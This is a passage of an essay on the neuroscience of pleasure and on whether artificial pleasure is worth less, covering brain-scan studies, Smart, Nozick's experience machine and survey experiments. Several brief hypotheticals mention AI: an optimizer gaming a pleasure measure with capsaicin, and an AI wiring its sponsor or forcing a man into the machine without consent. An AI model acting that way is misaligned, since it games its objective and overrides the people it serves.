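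The wording of the question also matters. Rømer Thomsen and colleagues note that the official criteria for depression combine loss of interest with loss of pleasure, which are roughly 'wanting' and 'liking'. Some questionnaires ask patients to rate how much they would enjoy an imaginary sunset. Some depressed people may react normally to a pleasure as it happens but give it low ratings when they remember or anticipate it. A scientist who used such a questionnaire to search for N might instead find how the brain predicts pleasure. It is better to ask people during the experience.

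### Pleasure on a brain scan

Researchers can also train a computer to recognise pleasure in a scan instead of searching for a single site. Kragel and colleagues used scans of 494 people from 28 earlier studies. In ten studies, people had looked at appetising food, erotic images, social scenes or signs of money, or listened to music. In the other 18, they had felt pain or unpleasant emotions, or done demanding mental tasks. The researchers used the computer to find a pattern that was present across the ten studies and absent from the 18.

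The main test was whether this pattern would also appear when new people experienced new pleasures. Each score below is the chance that a scan from the more rewarding condition will show more of the pattern than a scan from the other condition, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Comparison | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant drink or neutral drink | 13 | 0.80 |
| Choosing funny captions or plain ones | 24 | 0.82 |
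| Sign of a large or small cash reward | 26 | 0.68 |
| Winning or losing money | 26 | 0.68 |

Encouragingly, the computer recognised both drinks and jokes fairly well without having been trained on either, although with only 13 people the result for drinks fell just short of statistical significance. The weak scores for money are also encouraging, because the sums had little effect on how people felt. A different pattern, which other researchers had trained on money, separated wins from losses with a score of 0.85 but could not detect pleasure.

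Many studies of why psychiatric patients lose pleasure have used money tasks like these. If Kragel and colleagues are right, some of them may have repeated the dopamine mistake by measuring the pursuit of reward rather than pleasure. The pleasure pattern partly shares this problem, since two of its ten training studies used signs of money and did not check that people enjoyed them.

Kragel and colleagues also tested the pattern on scans from a naloxone experiment that used erotic pictures and money, apparently the one by Buchel and colleagues. Naloxone weakened the pattern's response to the pictures about as much as it reduced reported pleasure. So the response changes with reported pleasure when a drug alters both, which would not happen if the pattern only detected erotic pictures.

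Following one person's pleasure from moment to moment is much harder. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Brain representations of affective valence and intensity in sustained pleasure and pain*, put chocolate or capsaicin, the hot ingredient of chillies, into the mouths of 58 people, who kept rating how pleasant or unpleasant they felt. The researchers then tested their model on 62 new people. Its predictions of pleasantness correlated with the ratings at only 0.10, so they accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation (0.10² = 0.01). The result was too consistent to be chance, but the predictions were too weak for practical use. A second model, which predicted how strong the feeling was, pleasant or not, did better at 0.16. An optimizer that maximized intensity instead of pleasantness could score well by giving people capsaicin.

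More recent measures concern particular pleasures. In *Omissions of threat trigger subjective relief and prediction error-like signaling* (2025), a whole-brain pattern predicted how pleasant people found their relief when a threat did not come, with a correlation of 0.28, or about 8 per cent of the variation. *Neural representation of emotional valence in human amygdala and surrounding regions* (2026) trained a model on 20 people looking at 60 pictures, but the model predicted standard ratings of the pictures rather than what those people felt. If someone who hates dogs saw a picture of a puppy, the model would be marked correct for predicting that the picture was pleasant.

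Hot sauce allows a stricter design. In *The expectations humans have of a pleasurable sensation asymmetrically shape neuronal responses* (2024), people tasted strong and mild sauces, first without warning and later after coloured peppers on a screen indicated which was coming. Their expectations changed both their experience and their brain responses. As with the salty water, researchers can therefore compare different amounts of pleasure from the same thing in the mouth. Any serious candidate for N should track those differences in pleasure.

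Even a scan that measured pleasure perfectly would show only brain activity that codes for it. *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals* (2026) reports that the accumbens responded strongly to pictures that meant people were about to get food, but not clearly to erotic pictures, although a region in the lower front of the brain did respond to the erotic ones. So although the accumbens contains a hotspot, its activity on a human scan may reflect what people expect more than what they enjoy. A scanner also blurs the hotspot together with the 'wanting' tissue around it, and Kragel's pattern stopped working when the researchers averaged out the fine detail within each region.

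### One kind of pleasure or several

Identity theorists hope that the pleasures of sugar, jokes and music share one brain state. Smith and colleagues call such a shared state a "common neural currency", and think it likely if the brain is economical. The accumbens is involved in the rewards of food, sex, music, humour and company. Kragel's pattern for pictures and music also applied to drinks and jokes. Within the accumbens and the ventral pallidum, different pleasures produced recognisably similar activity.

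Art seems to fit as well. Researchers who scanned people looking at paintings report in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) that one brain system tracks what a picture shows, and another tracks how much pleasure it gives, using circuits that also respond to food or money. The study's data page, *Aesthetic_Neural_Architecture*, places the second system in the medial prefrontal cortex and in deeper areas that assess value. But a circuit that responds to money may track what something is worth to a person, which isn't always the same as how much they enjoy it.

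The evidence for several kinds of pleasure begins with people who get little or no pleasure from music but enjoy food and sex as much as anyone. *The pleasurable urge to move to music is unchanged* (2025), a study of this "musical anhedonia", takes this to imply that people have distinct responses to different sources of pleasure. Some researchers now think of musical anhedonia instead as a fault in the connections between brain areas. Such a fault could block pleasure from music even if all pleasures depend on the same response.

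Jokes are harder to explain on the one-system view. When Kragel and colleagues restricted their measure to areas that contain hotspots in rats, plus neighbouring areas of cortex, it recognised pleasant drinks about as well as before, but its score for humour fell by 0.33, to roughly the level of guessing. When they left those areas out, the score for humour went up. The insula, a fold of cortex at the side of the brain, also had separate patterns for music, food and erotic images. *Separable and integrated pleasantness coding for appetitive and aversive odors* (2026) reports that even within smell, pleasant and unpleasant odours have both separate and shared codes.

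Some of this disagreement comes from the methods. Kragel and colleagues designed their measure to find what different pleasures have in common and to ignore the rest, so it is unsurprising that they found something in common. They say this doesn't show that all pleasure is of one kind. Equally, a computer can distinguish enjoying a joke from enjoying a drink by the thinking that goes with the joke, even if the enjoyment is the same.

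Different pleasures probably reach a shared late stage in the brain by different routes. This explains why one person can lose pleasure in music alone, and why damage to the pallidum might affect pleasure more generally. An identity theorist could then take N, the brain state they identify with pleasure, to be the shared stage. But if the routes contribute part of what feels good, "pleasure" will be more like "jade", which names two different minerals, and there will be several Ns to find.

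To settle the matter, researchers would have to change activity in one hotspot and see whether every pleasure changed with it. So far the hotspot experiments have used almost nothing but sugar, partly because rats make a clear facial expression when they taste something sweet, and nobody has recognised one for a warm nest or a companion.

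## Whether pleasure from an artificial source is worth less

If researchers find a brain state that all pleasures share, somebody will eventually be able to produce it on request, without the things that usually cause it, such as a friend's company or a good dinner. The pleasure would be real, but many people think it would be worth less than the ordinary kind.

People who say that pleasure from an artificial source is worth less may mean that an hour of pleasure from a wire in the brain is worse in itself than an hour of equal pleasure in a friend's company. Or they may mean that the two pleasures are equally good, but a life spent on the wire lacks other good things, such as the friend. Someone who believes only the second claim has no reason to object to using the wire on an evening when no friend is free.

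### The contented electrode operator

Smart was a utilitarian as well as an identity theorist. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), he imagines a bald man of the future with separate electrodes in his skull for the pleasures of eating, drinking and sex. The man works a few hours a week and spends the rest of his time using a switch to stimulate his brain. Smart asks whether all our ethical planning should lead to this, and answers "Surely not."

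Smart then has trouble finding a reason. Utilitarians usually defend poetry against a simple game such as pushpin by its effects, since poetry develops the imagination and people seldom tire of it. The electrodes might do harm, if operators lost interest in everything else and the human race died out. Smart therefore imagines an operator who does a full share of work, comes home to a few hours at the switch, and suffers no after-effects. He concludes that a pure hedonist would have to call a society of such people satisfactory.

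Smart has no doubt that the operator is contented and enjoying himself, but hesitates to call him happy. For Smart, calling people happy partly describes them and partly expresses approval of their state, which we would welcome for ourselves. Two people could therefore agree about everything the operator feels and still disagree about whether he is happy. Smart regards that disagreement as an ultimate difference in attitude. He never withdraws the "Surely not", but once the operator's work and health are safe, little supports it except that most of us don't want to live that way.

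### Engineered happiness

In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, David Pearce (1995), who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, describes people whose genes keep them ecstatic without their being ecstatic about anything. He regards this as a legitimate way to live, and says the same of a human version of Olds and Milner's lever-pressing rats. But he thinks it would be only one of a great many options.

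Pearce argues that the objects of ordinary pleasures matter less than they seem to. People pursue a prize or a marriage because they expect it to make them lastingly happy, but most soon return to their usual mood, as lottery winners and newly-weds discover. If the brain keeps mood near a set level, much as a thermostat does with temperature, it makes more sense to change that level than to keep looking for better objects.

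In the future Pearce prefers, people would still take pleasure in particular things, and "gradients" of well-being would let them enjoy some more than others. Suppose a woman's mood is 50 points on an ordinary day, 60 when a friend visits and 40 when the friend cancels. If a genetic treatment adds 30 points to everything, her mood becomes 80, 90 and 70. The treatment now accounts for a good deal of her pleasure, but a visit still raises her mood by 10 points and a cancellation still lowers it by 10. Antidepressants can already do something similar on a smaller scale, and hardly anyone thinks a patient's enjoyment of a friend's company is worth less because of the pills.

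An artificial cause does not by itself make a pleasure worth less. The wire differs from the treatment because the pleasure it produces would be the same whether or not the friend came.

Pearce's proposed method is weaker than his argument. He relies on the lever-pressing rats as evidence, and he expects drugs or genes that increase dopamine to make people both blissful and energetic. If Berridge is right that dopamine mainly produces 'wanting', people might become very busy without enjoying themselves much more.

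### False pleasures and incorrect ones

Plato thought that some pleasures are false. In the *Philebus*, Socrates describes a man who expects to get a lot of gold and enjoys picturing how delighted he will be. If the gold never comes, Socrates says, his pleasure was false. Protarchus objects that only the man's belief was false. Socrates agrees that the man really felt pleasure, but points out that someone who believes something false still really believes it.

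Protarchus has a point. If a lottery company rings the wrong number to announce a win, the person who answers may be overjoyed, and that is a sensible reaction to what they believe. But they are overjoyed about the money, not about believing that they have it. When they learn the truth, they will probably feel that they had nothing to be happy about.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano took pleasure to be a kind of loving directed at an object, and he held that love can be correct or incorrect, much as a judgement can. A man who delights in a rival's illness may have all his facts right, but his pleasure is incorrect because the illness does not deserve it.

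Smart discusses a case that involves both mistakes. A sadist, the only conscious being in a universe, falsely believes that others are in agony and is delighted. Moore would have thought this worse than an empty universe. Smart thinks it is better, because the sadist is happy and has nobody to hurt. He suggests that we recoil because sadists in our own universe do harm, just as people who got an electric shock whenever they tasted cheese would come to find cheese disgusting.

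Distaste for the electrode might have a similar origin, since the artificial pleasures people know best include heroin and gin. That is a good reason to be suspicious of the distaste. But experience has also shaped our approval of pleasure, so Smart needs another reason to trust the approval and not the distaste.

Pleasure from a bare electrode passes both Plato's test and Brentano's fairly easily. Someone who enjoys a warm glow need not believe anything false about it. Brentano thought that in sensory pleasure people love the sensing itself, and a harmless glow doesn't seem unworthy of love. If something is wrong with getting pleasure this way, it is probably not that the pleasure is false or incorrect.

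### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974) contains the best-known argument against the view that only experience matters. In its thought experiment, neuropsychologists offer to float you in a tank and stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library. While you are in the tank, you believe everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside.

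Nozick expects most readers to refuse, for three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, but Nozick thinks someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind nor anything else. And we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

Nozick then imagines two more machines to supply what the experience machine lacks. A "transformation machine" would make you brave or kind before you plugged in, and a "result machine" would produce in the world whatever your actions would have produced. He thinks we would still object, because the machines would be living our lives for us.

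In a later version, from 1989, you plug in for life. Nozick adds the case of a man who never finds out that his critics only pretend to admire his work, that his partner is unfaithful and that his children detest him. Nozick describes him as "taking pleasure in things that aren't so". The man wants his children to love him, not just to enjoy feeling loved, and he enjoys it because he thinks they do.

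Most of this concerns what is missing from a life, and is compatible with the pleasure having its full value. Nozick allows that the machine's pleasures "would be quite acceptable in limited doses", which suggests he did not think them worthless. But he also says that we want important emotions to fit the facts. The deceived father's delight does not fit them, so this objection applies to the delight itself.

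### Three complaints

People who dislike artificial pleasure often treat three different complaints as one: that the pleasure is not about anything, that it is about something false, and that somebody imposed it without consent.

| Case | No object | False object | No consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa asks for the electrode and feels a glow | Yes, unless the glow counts | No | No |
| Bostrom's AI wires its sponsor | Yes, unless the glow counts | No | Yes |
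| A man chooses Nozick's machine | No | Yes | No |
| An AI puts him in the machine by force | No | Yes | Yes |
| Friends drag a man to a party, and he enjoys it | No | No | Yes |

A critic can complain that pleasure from an electrode alone has no object. Pleasure in the experience machine has objects, such as the novel a user seems to write or the friend they seem to make, but those objects don't exist. A person could choose to use either device.

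The man at the party enjoys himself, and his enjoyment is as good as anyone else's in the room, but he can still fairly object to how he got there. His complaint about consent has nothing to do with how good the pleasure is. Smart makes a similar point about the electrode. If we were told that we had to become electrode operators from tomorrow, we would be annoyed today, even if we knew we would be perfectly content by tomorrow evening. Contentment afterwards is poor evidence of consent, because the electrode would produce it whether or not we had consented.

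Consent to Nozick's machine is also weaker than it looks, because users forget that they agreed to enter, so nobody in the 1989 version can decide to leave.

Not every simulation involves false objects. David Chalmers has argued that someone who grew up in a simulation and thinks there is milk in the fridge may be right, because "milk" in that person's language means the simulated kind. Two people who meet in a shared simulation can become real friends. The complaint about false objects applies mainly to a machine that keeps its user alone and deceived.

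### Giving extra weight to truth

Feldman's proposal, truth-adjusted hedonism, tries to meet the complaint about false objects without giving up the idea that pleasure is the only good. Pleasure remains the only thing that makes a life better, but pleasure taken in something true counts for more. One simple way to write this is

value = pleasure in truths + *t* × pleasure in falsehoods,

where *t* is a number between 0 and 1. If *t* is 1, truth makes no difference. If it is 0, pleasure in falsehoods is worthless.

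The following figures are invented. In an ordinary week Leon gets 50 points of pleasure, 45 from things that are true and 5 from things he wrongly believes, such as that his colleagues love his singing. In the experience machine he would get 100 points, 80 from his imaginary novel and friends and 20 from how things look and taste to him, which he is not wrong about. With a bare electrode he would also get 100 points, all from being pleased to feel a glow.

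| Leon's week | Pleasure in truths | Pleasure in falsehoods | Value if *t* = 0.25 | Value if *t* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | 45 | 5 | 46.25 | 47.5 |
| Experience machine | 20 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Bare electrode | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Ordinary life scores higher than the machine only if *t* is below one third, and it is hard to see how we could determine the right value of *t*. The electrode scores higher than both at any value below 1. Leon is pleased that he is feeling a glow, and he really is feeling one, so his pleasure counts in full. Anyone who thinks the electrode is worse than the machine will find this ranking backwards.

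Moods that aren't about anything raise another problem. Suppose Leon wakes in a good mood worth 10 points after a good night's sleep. His mood is neither pleasure in a truth nor pleasure in a falsehood, so the formula gives it no value. Counting it as pleasure in a falsehood would make it worth only 2.5 points when *t* is 0.25, although Leon has made no mistake. Counting it in full is more sensible, but then a good mood caused by an electrode must also get the full 10 points if it isn't about anything either.

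Feldman has also suggested adjusting a pleasure's value for how far its object deserves to please us, which is closer to Brentano's idea. He could then count pleasure in the glow for less if the glow deserves little pleasure. But this adjustment would not help with a mood that has no object. Anyone who wants to rank Leon's Saturday mood above the same mood produced by a wire has to look at what the moods respond to.

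### What people choose

Nozick's argument depends on readers refusing the machine. To test whether they do, Dan Weijers gave questionnaires to four classes of first-year marketing and philosophy students in New Zealand in August 2012. Of the 79 students who read Nozick's own scenario, 66 (84 per cent) preferred reality (Weijers 2013, *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*).

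Some students refused for reasons that Nozick had tried to exclude. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused ignored part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. With those students left out, about 44 of the remaining 57, or 77 per cent, still refused.

A more serious suspicion is that people simply prefer whatever life they already have, a tendency that psychologists call status quo bias. Adam Kolber suggested in 1994 that one could test this by reversing the story. Felipe De Brigard did so in 2010. He told students that their lives so far had been a simulation and asked whether they wanted to unplug, with 24 students in each group. The Chronicle of Higher Education gives the results for three versions:

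| What the students learned about their real life | Chose reality |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They are in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

When De Brigard told another group that real life was nothing like the life they knew, 59 per cent chose to stay in the machine. He concluded that people are attached to the life they have been living, whether or not it is real.

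The groups were small, and with 24 people, a result of 54 per cent has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. De Brigard also never gave Nozick's original story to comparable students, so the drop from 84 per cent comes from comparing two different studies. The prison result is weak evidence about whether reality matters, because people who value both reality and comfort can reasonably decide against reality if it means living in a cell.

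Weijers tried to remove the distractions one at a time, testing each version on a separate group of students. The middle two figures below come from the differences given in Weijers (2018), *Experience Machine Experiments*, a set of conference slides.

| Version | Chose the machine |
|---|---|
| Nozick's story | 16% |
| A rewritten story with fewer distractions | About 32% |
| The same choice on behalf of a stranger | About 44% |
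| A stranger who has already spent half his time in the machine | 55% |

In the last version, the stranger had also had most of his best experiences in the machine, so neither option was clearly the status quo.

### What attachment to the present leaves unexplained

Support for the machine rose by about 40 percentage points between the first version and the last. The largest increase, 16 points, came from rewriting the story. Having people choose for a stranger added about 12, and may also have weakened their attachment to their own lives. Changing what the stranger was used to added only about 12 more. So status quo bias probably explains part of people's refusal to enter Nozick's machine, but not most of it.

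If the students had thought that only pleasure matters to how well a life goes, nearly all of them should have recommended the machine in the last version, where it offered a vastly more enjoyable life, but 45 per cent did not. Attachment to the present also does not easily explain the choice of De Brigard's 54 per cent, who gave up the only life they knew for one they had heard nothing about. Some may have been curious, or hoped that it would be better. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds risk aversion as an explanation. That might account for people refusing an untried machine, but not for their leaving a familiar one for an unknown reality.

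Basil Smith suggested in 2011 that the students were thinking about other people, since unplugging would mean losing everyone they knew. Weijers tested this idea on American adults he recruited online. When the machine was for one person only, 42 per cent of 140 people said that accepting it would be best for them. Another 101 people read that their friends and family had all gone into separate machines and would never be in touch with them again. In this group, 68 per cent accepted.

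Weijers infers that reality loses about half its value without existing relationships. This doesn't count against Nozick, because wanting to spend time with one's actual sister rather than an improved imitation is one of the clearest examples of caring about what is real. People whose sister is permanently gone may accept the imitation because they can no longer be with her.

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found another large shift in 2018 when they replaced the machine with a pill. Only 29 per cent of their participants accepted the machine, but 53 per cent accepted an "experience pill", which makes people feel much better without changing what they perceive. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who take the pill stay in touch with reality. They give up feelings that suit their situation in exchange for more pleasure. Someone who had taken it might know that it was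 raining on their wedding and still feel marvellous.

The pill is therefore a better test of pleasure without its proper object than the machine. The results suggest that people mind false objects more than feelings that don't fit, though 47 per cent still did not want the pill. But a pill is also more familiar than a tank, so some of the 24-point difference may reflect discomfort with the equipment.

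Several philosophers have tried to avoid the bias by removing the choice. Roger Crisp asks readers to compare two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one in a machine. When Rowland put a comparison like this to people in 2017, more than 90 per cent favoured the real life, but the questionnaire had no option for saying that the lives were equally good. Even a convinced hedonist might choose the real life, because doing so gives up no pleasure. Suppose each life contains 100 points of pleasure and the hedonist thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that reality is worth another 10. The real life then has an expected value of 100.1 and the other has 100. It would be better to ask how much more pleasure the machine would have to offer for the two lives to be equally good.

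Stevenson (2018) notes in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* that hedonists take such results to show no widespread intuition against their view. Hedonists are right that the 84 per cent figure was misleading. But a roughly even split supports hedonism no more than it supports Nozick, and even unanimous agreement would show only what people want.

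### Muehlhauser's explanation

Muehlhauser (2011), in *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, uses neuroscience to support the refusal to plug in. He addresses people who think that everyone acts only for pleasure, or that a superintelligent machine would be safe if it maximised pleasure. He asks whether they would let scientists attach them to a machine that gives maximal pleasure and send them into deep space, where nobody could interfere. Most say no. He then argues that the brain's separation of 'wanting' and 'liking' explains why people can desire things other than pleasure and why they would refuse the machine.

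His best evidence is an experiment in which researchers made rats salt-deficient for the first time in their lives. The rats had always found very salty water unpleasant, yet their brains showed signs of 'wanting' it before they had ever enjoyed it. So a mammal can be drawn to something without having learned that it is pleasant.

This shows that people could want more than pleasure, but it doesn't explain why they refuse the machine. A student answering a questionnaire about an imaginary tank is making a judgement rather than feeling the pull of 'wanting'. If real machines existed, 'wanting' might well pull people towards them, as it pulled the rats to the lever. The separation of 'wanting' and 'liking' also can't explain why support for the machine rose from 16 to 55 per cent as Weijers changed the wording, since the students' brains were presumably much the same in every group.

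A commenter on the essay objects that a better machine could stimulate 'wanting' as well as 'liking'. Its user would then both crave and enjoy the pleasure, and nothing in Muehlhauser's account of the brain would give anyone a reason to refuse it. Many people would refuse anyway, because what they want is to visit Costa Rica or see their children do well.

The neuroscience does not justify the refusal either. Addicts 'want' drugs they no longer enjoy, and nobody concludes that the drugs must be good for them in some way unrelated to pleasure. Muehlhauser would need a further premise about value to infer what is worth having from what people want.

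A hedonist might try to debunk the refusal with the same facts, by treating the desire for reality as a craving disconnected from pleasure. But this assumes that the refusal comes from 'wanting', which Muehlhauser has not established. Wanting one's children's love to be real doesn't look much like a craving, because it survives reflection and fits the person's other aims. Muehlhauser's conclusion that people desire more than pleasure is probably true, but the answers to his first question support it better than the findings about rats do.

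### Caring about what is real

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends refusing to enter an experience machine, without claiming that everyone should refuse. He thinks the usual stories leave too much open, so he specifies a machine in which the user is alone and badly deceived. One user is a physicist who spends a joyful career trying to work out the laws of her simulated world. The machine feeds her data that are false even about the simulation and makes her miss the mistakes in her reasoning, so her theory is nonsense.

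Carlsmith thinks that if the physicist learned the truth, she might reasonably want to leave, even for a somewhat less pleasant life. She was trying to understand physics, and her joy came from believing that she had. Similarly, someone who wants to know the history of Rome can turn down a more entertaining false history, even if they could press a button to make themselves believe it. They don't have to show that the true history will bring them more pleasure or help anybody else.

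Carlsmith thinks reality has value that other things can outweigh. Someone who likes both apples and oranges can still prefer a hundred apples to one rotten orange, so choosing the experience machine over a prison doesn't show that a person is indifferent to reality. In response to De Brigard's results, he also jokes that people may look at their stale toast and tax forms and think that if this is a life designed for pleasure, the real world must be terrible.

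A hedonist can reply that the physicist is making herself worse off for the sake of an ideal. Carlsmith doesn't much mind if she is. He argues that people choose between pleasure and other things they care about, and need not be trying to get as much well-being as possible. This is a good defence of her choice, but it doesn't settle whether her pleasure in the machine was worth less while it lasted.

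Carlsmith has a friend who would happily plug into an experience machine if the world's problems were solved, and Carlsmith would be glad for the friend to have the chance. But Nozick holds that a connection to reality matters whether or not we want it, and that we want it because it matters. On that view, the friend would be missing something important, however pleased he was.

Surveys cannot settle whether Nozick or Carlsmith is right, because surveys record what people want, and Nozick's claim is about what matters even to people who don't want it. His evidence is mainly that a life of undetected deception seems bad to people who hear it described. Carlsmith's claim needs less support, since it requires only that people may reasonably care about things besides their own experience. If he is right, the same machine could be a bad choice for the physicist and a good one for his friend, and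 anyone offering it to them would first have to find out what each cared about.
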